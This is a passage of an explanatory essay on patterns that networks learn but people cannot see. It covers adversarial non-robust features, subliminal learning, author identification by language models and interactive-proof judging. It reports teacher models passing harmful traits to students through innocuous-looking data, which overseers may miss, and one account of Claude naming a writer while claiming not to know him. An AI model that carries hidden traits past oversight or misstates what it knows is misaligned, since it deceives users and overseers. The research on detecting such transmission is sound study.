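Chess networks can be uneven too, like the models that miscounted coffee mugs. The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied is rated about 2750 in ordinary chess, the level of a top grandmaster. In Chess960, which keeps the same rules of movement but shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, it plays at nearer amateur level, according to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. It chooses moves without a search, so it can't make up for an unfamiliar position by calculating. Many of the patterns behind its rating evidently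 depend on the usual starting position, which a student learning them from the network would need to know.

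## Patterns in training data that models learn from and people cannot see

Researchers can prove that data contain a pattern even if nobody can see it. They train a new network on data in which only that pattern is linked to the answers, then test it on a task people can score, such as naming the animal in a photograph. If the network does well, it must have learned from the pattern. Schut and colleagues used a similar test when they trained student networks on AlphaZero's chess concepts. Their training material was chess positions, which a grandmaster can at least study, while the experiments below used mislabeled photographs and lists of numbers.

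### Photographs with the wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. A change too small for people to notice can switch the network's label for a photograph from a confident "dog" to a confident "cat". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the networks were responding to real patterns in the photographs, whereas researchers had mostly treated such errors as quirks of the networks.

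"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. Let the label *y* be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average, meaning it tends to be higher for cats. It is robust if the average stays positive after someone makes the most damaging small change to each picture. A useful feature that fails this test is a non-robust feature.

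A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose a function adds up the brightness of 5,000 pixels and subtracts the brightness of 5,000 others, and the result is on average 5,000 higher for cats than for dogs. That difference averages half a step per pixel on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which nobody could see. But changing each of those pixels in a dog picture by one step in the right direction raises the result by 10,000, twice the average difference between cats and dogs.

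To find out whether ordinary photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered a picture of, say, a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this to a whole training set, choosing a new category for each picture. To a person, the result would have looked like a set of photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

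| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new category chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The last row, where a fixed rule chose the categories, has the lowest scores but provides the best evidence. With random categories, the alterations may have added faint traces of visible features, and Gabriel Goh found that a network could gain a little accuracy from these. With a fixed rule, the visible features point to the wrong answer. If the rule labeled every dog "cat", a network that learned from the shape of the dogs would call ordinary dogs cats. To get 43.7% right, the new network must have learned from something other than what people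 see in the pictures, and ordinary photographs must contain it too.

It could still be a shortcut, because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs.

### What the first network adds

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the new network might be learning about the old one from the altered pictures. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 only briefly, until it got 63.1% of the test photographs right, and used it to label the 50,000 training photographs. He then removed every photograph it had labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 photographs, which were unaltered but mislabelled, got 49.7% right on the ordinary test.

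In his second demonstration, he trained a network to read handwritten digits and had it label pictures of clothes as digits, so a dress might be labeled "8". A second network trained only on these labeled pictures read 91% of real digits correctly. The pictures contained no digits, so the information must have come from the labels the first network assigned. A second network may therefore learn from information that is in the combination of inputs and labels, not in the inputs alone.

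Ilyas and colleagues replied that this restated their own hypothesis. They argued that the new network does pick up features of the old one, but that those features work on ordinary photographs only because the photographs contain them. For instance, a half-trained network might label green pictures "frog", and a new network would learn to associate green with frogs, which is often right. They also got their result with new networks of a different design, which could not have copied the old network's weights.

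An experiment by Preetum Nakkiran gave them a further argument. He made altered pictures that a network misclassified just as reliably, but a new network could not learn to classify ordinary photographs from them. If consistent labels from a trained network were enough, his pictures should have worked too. His result also limits the original claim, because it means some adversarial examples don't use features of the photographs at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

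### Are non-robust features real?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a real feature should help with more than one kind of learning. Ilyas and colleagues had tested only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Li and colleagues added three methods that don't need labels, in which the network learns to recognise two versions of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. They trained networks by each method on pictures containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and measured how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. A score of 1 means the classifier did as well as it did when the network had learned from ordinary pictures.

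On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.791 with every method, while non-robust features fell as low as 0.307. Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs that had learned in the same way, but badly between networks that had learned in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of learning.

This result weakens the idea that networks have learned something about cats that people have missed, since a deep fact about cats would probably be useful for several purposes. It doesn't contradict the first experiment, because a pattern can predict labels accurately and still be of little use for filling in a hidden patch.

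Another explanation for adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has separate directions for, so the directions overlap. A small change to the input can then activate many overlapping features at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that in small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed how easily the network was misled, and changing how easily it was misled changed the amount of superposition. In a standard image network they could test only the second effect, and found that training the network to resist adversarial examples changed its superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that vulnerability more than triples as superposition forms in an artificial network, but notes that much of the evidence from ordinary networks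 comes from indirect measurements.

If superposition is the main cause, many of the invisible patterns reflect how networks store information more than what photographs contain. That explanation would still have to explain how new networks learned from such patterns and then classified ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis themselves write that researchers have reached no consensus on the mechanism.

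### People are slightly sensitive too

Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns imperceptible. Forced-choice experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues at Google suggest that this is slightly too strong, because people agreed with the networks on 52% of trials at the smallest change. A two-point effect could easily have a cause other than perception, so the value of the experiments depends on their controls.

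If people preferred the sharper or less distorted picture, they might agree with the networks by accident. In one experiment, the researchers therefore made two versions of the same photograph, such as one altered towards "cat" and one towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Someone who always chose the less distorted version would give the same answer to both questions and score 50% overall. People's answers changed with the question. For changes of 2 to 16 brightness steps, their average bias was 5 to 7 percentage points above chance and grew with the size of the change.

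*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. Like the radiologists who sensed an abnormality they could not locate, they had information they couldn't describe.

Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures altered towards the same category, one using a convolutional network, which builds up a picture from small neighbouring areas, and the other using a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. People more often chose the self-attention version as the better example of the category. Its alterations tended to follow edges in the photograph, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the strength of those edges. People may therefore have been responding at least partly to faint changes in shape. The less visible texture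 that networks also use may affect people even less.

Dujmović and colleagues found that people's agreement with networks on abstract adversarial images varied greatly between people and between images, and mostly reflected guesses from obvious features. This is compatible with the result for slightly altered photographs, because the abstract images were very different from those. Together, the two results suggest that people share only a small part of the networks' sensitivity.

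### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can learn a trait from training data that has no apparent connection to it. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had this "teacher" continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. After training, the student named owls as its favourite animal more often than before. They called this subliminal learning and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. They also found it when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning, and some of the transmitted traits were harmful.

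Several teams have repeated the experiment on smaller models that anyone can download, and the size of the effect varies widely. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raised a model's preference for wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% when they trained and tested it with its standard opening line. With a different opening line, the figure reached 97.9%. They found no effect for dolphins. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports preferences of almost 100% in Meta's Llama 3.1, a model in which Nief and colleagues found no effect. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 lists instead of 10,000 and tuned their training settings separately, which may explain some of the difference.

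Two controls rule out the simplest explanations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) checked whether training on numbers could in itself change a model's favourite animal. They also trained students on lists from a teacher with a neutral instruction, and the internal activity of these students hardly moved in the direction associated with any of the animals. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect. Shuffling leaves the count of every number unchanged, so the effect must depend on the order of the numbers and not just on an owl-loving model writing certain numbers more often.

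Hadley and Gultepe report that the original team could not find the trait in the lists, either by using other language models as judges or by giving a model the lists as examples to read instead of as training data. They also state that the patterns are invisible to human inspection, but they describe no test of this. A researcher could easily test it by showing people pairs of lists, one from an owl-loving teacher and one from a neutral teacher, and telling them after each choice whether they were right. People would probably do badly, but the test is worth running because ophthalmologists learned in fifteen minutes to tell men's retinas from women's.

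### Why teacher and student must start out alike

The effect usually disappears if the student is a different model from the teacher. This is evidence that the lists don't contain a code that any reader could learn, such as extra nines to represent a cat's nine lives. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters.

In the simplest case, teacher and student begin with identical weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside a network. Acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On unrelated inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each weight affects each output. A student that takes one small training step towards those outputs changes its own weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between the two changes is

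Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖²

This is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. The student's first step therefore never moves the student away from the trait, and moves it closer whenever the teacher's change affects the unrelated outputs at all.

For example, a model might have only two weights, *a* and *b*, where *a* is its liking for owls and *a* + *b* is the number it writes. If the teacher's *a* rises by 1, its numbers rise by 1. A student trained to write higher numbers raises both weights by ½, because both affect the number equally. Its liking for owls therefore rises by half as much as the teacher's did, even though its training included nothing about owls. In a model that writes *b* − *a* instead, the same training would lower *a* by ½, and the student would like owls less.

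*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the first step, near the shared starting point. As the teacher moves further from that point, its outputs become clearer at first, but eventually a student can recover less of the change.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether subliminal learning occurs over many training steps. They trained one network, the teacher, to read handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs that had no meaning. A second network, the student, started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to reproduce the teacher's three meaningless outputs on pictures of random noise. Although it saw only noise in training, the student then read 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about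 10% for guessing.

At each step, the student's change in weights overlapped only very slightly with the change that would improve how well it reads digits. The overlap was positive on 78% of steps, and the average cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) was below 0.01. When Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student reproduced the meaningless outputs as well as before. In this small network, tiny overlaps added up to produce nearly the whole effect. According to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the overlap weakens when the extra outputs are few compared with the width of the layer that feeds them.

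### Competing accounts of what the student learns

Large language models are harder to analyse. One early proposal was that certain numbers and animals are entangled, so that making a model more likely to write "087" also makes it more likely to write "owl". Simon Schrodi and colleagues later found that the effect persisted without the entangled numbers. It depended mostly on the small share of positions in the lists where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different digits.

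Blank and colleagues explain how those digits could change a preference. They found that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, much like adding a concept vector, and that training on the teacher's lists shifts the student's activity similarly. Suppressing this direction while the teacher wrote its lists removed nearly all the effect, and undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half. Their account also predicts which preferences can pass through numbers. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not change the original model's stated preference, and students did not acquire these preferences either.

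Hadley and Gultepe found no such vector in students whose teachers had received a written instruction, only in students whose teachers they had altered by adding a vector directly. The results may differ partly because Hadley and Gultepe looked for the direction that represents cats as a topic, while Blank and colleagues looked for whatever shift the instruction caused. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they tried to learn a vector from the instructed teachers' lists, so the conflict is not fully settled.

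Hadley and Gultepe found good evidence that the link between animals and numbers is mostly accidental. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. If the link depended on meaning, noise should have weakened the effect, but it became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. They therefore think of the teacher as something close to a random scrambler, whose scrambling can be undone only by a student that scrambles in the same way. On that view, number lists from a lion-loving teacher need not resemble lists from a tiger-loving one. Yet *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up similar traits along with the teacher's own, so some relation between meanings seems to survive.

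It is also unclear whether a student acquires a preference or just a tendency to mention the animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that studies using teachers that love a particular animal can't distinguish the two. Blank and colleagues say that a student trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal, which suggests a preference.

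Nief and colleagues are the most sceptical that the effect matters in practice. Most of the replications train the student with LoRA, a method that takes less computation because it leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest for corrections of medium size and vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full training. It isn't clear how far this applies to the original results, because Cloud and colleagues got many of them by training OpenAI models through the company's own service, and OpenAI doesn't publish its method.

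The effect also depends on the instructions a student receives during testing. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, one student that preferred wolves had trained with the standard opening line, which introduces it as Qwen, the name of the model. It chose wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with that line and 12.9% of the time without it. An overseer who tested only without the line would have concluded that the teacher had passed on almost nothing.

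### Recovering the trait from the data

A failed attempt to train a student is therefore weak evidence that the data are harmless. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents a more sensitive test. The paper proves that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, the instruction the teacher received makes the teacher's lists more probable than any other instruction would. In principle, anyone with a copy of the original model can recover that instruction by trying every possible one.

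Nobody can try every possible instruction, so the researchers first had a computer search for a set of internal numbers that could stand in for the instruction and make the lists as probable as possible. They then asked the model to put these numbers into words and kept the sentences that fitted the lists best. The resulting instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A related earlier method named it in 17, and seven methods that searched for the words in other ways never did.

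Their method identified the animal even for models whose students had acquired no preference. The lists contained the information, but the students had not learned it. After Hu and colleagues changed how they trained the students, students of some of these models acquired the preference.

They also tried the method on real examples of better and worse answers, of the kind developers use to train chatbots. From a large collection, they selected examples that would make a model flatter its users or behave maliciously, although the examples looked unrelated to either trait. For almost every model, at least one of three runs produced an instruction that revealed the trait, while randomly chosen examples almost always led to bland instructions. The method worked even when one model selected the examples and a different model read them, so a shared starting point isn't always necessary. However,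 the recovered instructions can include invented details, such as a warning about carbohydrates in one that correctly described flattery.

An overseer with the right model can thus sometimes learn what a dataset will teach without knowing in advance what to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) calls the need for such advance knowledge the main weakness of many earlier methods and proposes another way to avoid it. But Hu and colleagues tested only data designed to carry a trait, and a single instruction may capture only the most prominent effect.

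Even a correct answer such as "this teacher loved cats" doesn't describe the pattern. No one can yet explain which features of a list of numbers mean cats, and no one can say what the non-robust features of a cat photograph are. Training a second network proves that the information exists, and in the photographs it also shows that the cues people usually use aren't needed. But it can't show that the information is what someone claims it is. For example, a network trained to predict beer drinking from knee X-rays could pass its shortcuts on to a second network, which would then also predict beer drinking better than chance.

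## Naming the author of an unsigned text

During training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a passage. Clues to who wrote the passage make the next token easier to predict, so a model could plausibly learn to use clues that readers miss. In 2026 several writers reported that a model had named them from text they had never published.

The evidence is clearest for prediction itself. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess each next token in ordinary web text, showing them the right one after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, players were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and a model more than a thousand times smaller also beat every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and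 scored between 26% and 32%.

The comparison is awkward because people don't think in tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether it shrank because word fragments had put the players at a disadvantage or because the filter had removed rare names, which models are good at predicting.

Language models are also trained to give every possible token a probability, not to make one best guess. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so in a second experiment people saw two candidate tokens and judged how likely each was to be the real one. Each judgment gives a ratio between two tokens' probabilities, and in principle the ratios of all tokens to the right one are enough to calculate the right one's probability. For example, if only three words are possible, and someone thinks the right one is twice as likely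 as each of the others, the ratios to the right word are 1, ½ and ½. These add up to 2, so the person gives the right word a probability of 1/2. The researchers estimated the full sum from a sample of likely tokens, and people did worse than GPT-2 small, a weak model even then. But people are bad at stating probabilities, and some participants found the scoring confusing, so this test may understate what they can predict.

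*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may outperform people because they store more general knowledge. The same doubt applies to recognising authors, since a reader may see a clue without knowing which author it identifies.

### Guessing facts about a writer

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues tested whether models could infer personal facts from online comments. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and labelled the users' age, sex, location, income and four other attributes. GPT-4, the best of the nine models tested, matched the labels 85.5% of the time.

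The labels were guesses the researchers made by reading the comments. They could also see which Reddit forum each comment came from and search the web in difficult cases, while the models had only the text. Because the researchers' answers were the answer key, no model could outscore them, and if GPT-4 relied on the same mistaken stereotype as the researchers, its answer would be marked correct. The study is better evidence that a model can do cheaply what took the researchers about 112 hours than that it perceives patterns people cannot.

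Human readers could often see the clues. In an invented example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. Anyone can read the phrase, but few people outside Australia know to associate it with Melbourne.

After software deleted place names, ages, dates and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Staab and colleagues also report that deletion hardly mattered for the facts people had found hardest to infer, where accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%. That is a difference of one answer, from 9 right out of 13 to 8.

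### What writers reported

The journalist Kelsey Piper described her experiments in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, April 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the author from 125 words of an unpublished column, which ChatGPT and Gemini attributed to other writers. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier.

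Other people reported similar results. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel. In *Claude knows who you are* (2026), a self-described minor internet personality reports that Claude reliably named him while claiming not to know who he was. The LessWrong version, *claude knows who you are*, adds that his sample was about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, which he had hardly mentioned online.

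These are anecdotes, and a reader can't calculate a success rate from them. Piper tried several kinds of text and some sensible controls, but according to SFist's *writer discovers claude opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), she had a set of secret tests that "I only reveal when they fall". One reader on LessWrong counted four successes and four failures, and thought the successes "felt closer to content association than superhuman stylometry". (Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style.)

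### A test on reviews that were never public

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) counted failures as well as successes. Their largest collection contains 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. One member of the study team had helped run the conference, and he alone handled these reviews, with approval from an ethics board. The models received one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidate authors.

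Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of them. A random pick from the 3,342 reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time. Other models ranged from 48.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the public texts, DeepSeek's stated confidence averaged 43%, but it was right about 5% of the time, so a confident answer is not in itself evidence that the model recognized the author.

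The results for Fable 5.2 also depended on the kind of text:

| Texts | Number | Author named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six people | 398 | 56.0% |
| Conference reviews from 2020 | 15,136 | 55.5% |
| New research papers (any co-author counted) | 120 | 46.2% |
| New short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% |
| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% |
| New public peer reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% |

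The choice of texts can raise or lower the figures. The 69% for Reddit in the paper's summary covers only the most active users, and the figure is 24% when every user counts equally. A commercial detector classified about half of the public peer reviews as written by AI, and leaving those out raises the figure for peer reviews from 21.4% to 39.3%.

### Was the text in the training data?

A model could name the author of a published essay by recalling the essay. Testers can rule this out by using texts that were never public or that appeared after the model was finished. The conference reviews were never public. People posted all the new public texts after Opus 5.5 was released, and it still named the username behind 17% of the Reddit comments.

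These tests rule out the possibility that a model remembered the text, but models still seem to need some memory of the author. Desai and colleagues gave models only a person's name and asked them to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it had rated 0 and 76% of those it had rated 3. It also named the author for 4% of the stories by people with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and for every story by people with more than 10,000 ratings there. Piper found the same limit when she tried texts by friends who publish little under their own names.

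Claude also sometimes named Piper herself as the author of her friends' texts. A reader of her article suggested that the model might have learned that she plays this guessing game, which would make her name a good guess for any text of roughly the right kind. A model that named Piper for every thoughtful essay would be right every time she tested it on her own work. A tester can check for this by including similar texts by other people and counting how often the model attributes them to her.

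### Does the topic give the author away?

Testers can withhold the text to measure how much its topic alone reveals about the author. Desai and colleagues did this with 34 recent papers. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote the paper, it named one 76% of the time. The topic therefore explains a good part of the model's success on papers. Style may not explain the rest, because the full text also contains citations, methods and results.

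Peer reviews give a clearer result, since many people could have reviewed the same paper. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 28.4% of the time when it had the review, and 2.0% of the time when it had only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper. Some reviewers cite their own work, which is an obvious clue. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who did so, but also 17% of those who did not.

A stricter test uses texts in which every candidate author writes about the same topics. Suppose a tester first gives a model 100 new texts, each by one of 20 equally likely authors. Guessing would get 5 right on average. If the model gets 17 right, that is strong evidence of a signal, since a guesser would do that well only about once in 100,000 attempts. But the signal may be the topic, if one author always writes about gardening and another about tax. The tester then collects 100 more texts in which all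 20 authors write about the same subjects, and the model gets 8 right. A guesser would get at least 8 about 13% of the time, so the second test gives little reason to think the model recognises anything besides the topic.

But 100 texts are too few to rule out a weak ability. With 1,000 matched texts, a model with a true success rate of 8% would get about 80 right, while guessing would get about 50.

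Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, ran a test of this kind using the titles and abstracts of scientific papers. Each paper came with five candidate authors, one of them correct. The researchers chose the other four at random or used one of two databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, to find people who worked on similar topics. The model gave each candidate a probability, and the researchers checked whether the true author was in the smallest group of candidates whose probabilities added up to at least half.

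The last column of the table shows how often a randomly chosen group of the same average size would include the author.

| Source of the other four candidates | Average size of group | Author in group | Expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from unrelated fields | 1.82 | 84.1% | 36% |
| Similar topics, Semantic Scholar | 1.95 | 61.6% | 39% |
| Similar topics, OpenAlex | 2.78 | 51.5% | 56% |

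Gloire and Mitra conclude that matching topics weakens the effect but does not eliminate it. This holds for the candidates from Semantic Scholar, but with those from OpenAlex, which they consider the closer match, the model did no better than chance by this measure. The result doesn't apply to Fable 5.2, because they used older models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, and abstracts, which contain much less of a person's writing than full reviews. Nobody has yet reported testing Fable 5.2 with topic-matched candidates.

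### Does the account carry a name?

A chat program may pass a model the user's name, saved preferences or earlier conversations. This happened to Desai and colleagues in an early run, when Claude quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. They ran nearly all the later tests through a direct connection that doesn't pass on these details. They also removed bylines, email addresses and reviewers' names from the texts.

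Piper had a friend repeat her test on his own computer, and Claude gave the same answer. One of her readers at first got other names, then noticed that they came from a list of favourite writers in his saved preferences. After he deleted the list, Claude named Piper. Leaked information can therefore hide a real ability as well as create the false appearance of one, so testers need an account with no saved information.

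Testers can prevent selective reporting by fixing the list of texts before the test and publishing the result for every one. Even complete results can mislead if most of the volunteers are well-known writers, who are the easiest to recognise.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Models will explain their answers when asked, but Piper called some of the explanations "absolute nonsense". For example, Claude argued that the film she reviewed was a favourite in the effective altruism movement, which she has often written about. She suspects that models detect small habits in her prose and make up the deductions afterwards.

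The explanations Desai and colleagues collected were more accurate. They had a model with web search check 5,414 factual claims in explanations of the conference reviews, and it found support for 95.9% of them. But a stated reason may be true and still have played no part in the answer. A person who recognises a friend's voice on the telephone might correctly mention the accent but have relied on something else.

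A tester can check whether a model needed the cues it cited by changing them and seeing whether its answer changes. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a story from *The New Yorker* to Joyce Carol Oates, citing its sentence fragments, sentences beginning with "For", and threatening speech without quotation marks. A tester could complete the fragments and add the quotation marks without changing the plot. If the model still named Oates, it had not needed those cues. The tester should also make equally large changes to features the model didn't mention, since any editing might change the answer.

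Each version of the text needs several runs, because a model can give different answers to the same text. When Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments, it gave the same name every time for only 32.6% of them. Most of the variation was between one wrong name and another.

The researchers ran one test of this kind, on the easier question of whether a person or an AI had written a text. In 9.5% of its explanations for texts by people, Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it was older than AI writing tools. The researchers took 190 texts that mentioned a year and changed every year to 2026. For each of the three strongest models they tested, at most 4 of the 190 verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, about as many as when they reran the unchanged texts. Opus 5.5 apparently didn't need the dates to reach its verdicts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did depend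 on dates, changing 30 of its verdicts on who had supplied the ideas, compared with 11 in a repeat run.

As with the race signal in X-rays, a verdict that survives the change doesn't prove that the model ignored the cue.

Desai and colleagues also tested style as a whole by having Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise their style but keep their meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16% on the private reviews, but only from 35% to 31% on papers. Wording therefore seems to matter a great deal for reviews and little for papers. However, the rewriting may also have removed some content, and it made the texts read more like AI prose, which could itself have lowered the model's accuracy.

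A model may also fail to use a signal that is present. Barkhordar and Thapa's *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether models could tell which AI model had written a piece of computer code. After the researchers standardised the code's surface features, a simple program trained for the task still distinguished GPT-5's code from other models' code 93% to 96% of the time. Models without this training were right at most 58% of the time, because they had been relying on surface cues such as length and comments. Most of the models tested were small or fast, so stronger models might do better.

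### A fair comparison with people

None of this shows that people can't do the same. Desai and colleagues compare the models with one another and with trained detection programs, but give no human score for naming authors. Gloire and Mitra tested twenty graduate researchers, who each judged five papers with five candidates per paper and ranked the true author first 11% of the time. The model did so 42% of the time, which the paper describes as a nearly fourfold improvement.

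But guessing would have scored 20%. If the 100 judgments were independent, a guesser would score 11% or lower only about once in 80 attempts, so ignorance alone probably doesn't explain the result. The participants may have favoured the best-known name, or given several candidates equal confidence so that none ranked clearly first. Either way, people who score below chance are a poor baseline, and it is fairer to say that the model was right about twice as often as a guesser would be.

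Graduate researchers are also the wrong people to test, because attributing texts is not their job. Forensic linguists compare an unsigned text with samples by each suspected author, looking at spelling, punctuation, favourite phrases and the frequency of common words, often using software. Such methods can be powerful. Desai and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which Shawndra Hill and Foster Provost correctly identified who wrote a paper 40% to 45% of the time from its citations alone.

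A fair test would give trained analysts and the model the same unsigned texts, the same candidates and the same samples of each candidate's writing, with topics matched. The analysts would need enough time, and practice with feedback. The samples matter most, because they reduce the advantage of a model trained on thousands of pages by the people it names. If the model still did much better, it would probably be detecting something in the prose that analysts miss. If it no longer did better, its advantage would have come from its training text. I have found no published test of this kind.

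## Judges who cannot see what the model sees

The people who tested whether a model could name the author of an unsigned text could mark its answers without recognising the author's style themselves, because they knew who had written each text. Computer scientists have studied judges in a similar position since the 1980s, in the theory of interactive proofs. A judge with limited abilities questions a much more capable party, the prover, and has to decide whether the prover's claim is true.

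### The two-ball test

*ZKPs* (2020), a survey of cryptographic methods, gives a standard example. A colour-blind man has a friend with normal sight, who gives him a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. He doubts that anyone can tell them apart. He holds both behind his back, shows her one, hides it again, and tosses a coin to decide whether to show her the same ball or the other one. She then says whether he switched. They repeat this many times.

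If the balls differ in colour, she is right every time. If they are identical, she can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is (½)²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 right answers, he has good reason to believe the balls differ, even though he still can't see the difference.

Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, describe the same kind of test for someone who says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. They ask for 50 right answers out of 50, but a real perceiver may be less reliable. Suppose the friend has weak colour vision and gets 70 right out of 100. The chance that a guesser gets at least *k* right in *n* rounds is

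P = [C(*n*, *k*) + C(*n*, *k* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* rounds the friend gets right. The formula gives (4 + 1)/16, or 31%, for at least three right out of four. It gives about 0.00004, or one in 25,000, for at least 70 out of 100, so a friend who does that well almost certainly perceives something.

The score also gives a rough estimate of how often she perceives the difference. If she sees it in a share *s* of the rounds and guesses in the others, her expected score is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, so a score of 70% suggests that she sees it in about 40% of the rounds. The two of them have to agree on the number of rounds beforehand, because otherwise a guesser could stop after a lucky streak.

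The judge must also hide whether he switched. If his shoulder always moves when he does, a friend who sees no colours could get every answer right. A model could get similar clues from file names, or from a folder that lists all the positive cases first.

### What the right answers prove

The friend's answers show that the balls differ, but not necessarily in colour. One ball might have a scratch that she can see and he has never noticed. He could run a negative control by repeating the test under a light that makes red and green look the same to her. If she still got every answer right, she would be using something other than colour.

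The same problem is harder to solve with medical images. Suppose an overseer replaces the balls with one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's. Any two people's retinas differ in many ways, so a model could detect every switch from differences unrelated to sex. The overseer needs to use new photographs in every round and toss a coin to decide whether the next one comes from the men or the women. Passing this test shows that the two groups of photographs differ somehow. The network that predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays would pass a similar test.

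The judge also has to know which item he showed. The colour-blind man knows because he made the switch himself. Arora and Barak give a similar mathematical test. The prover claims that two diagrams of points and lines have different structures. The judge picks one diagram at random, shuffles the labels on its points, and asks which diagram the copy came from. If the structures are the same, the copy could have come from either, and the prover can only guess. The judge can make as many copies as he likes and always knows which diagram he copied, even if he can't compare the structures himself.

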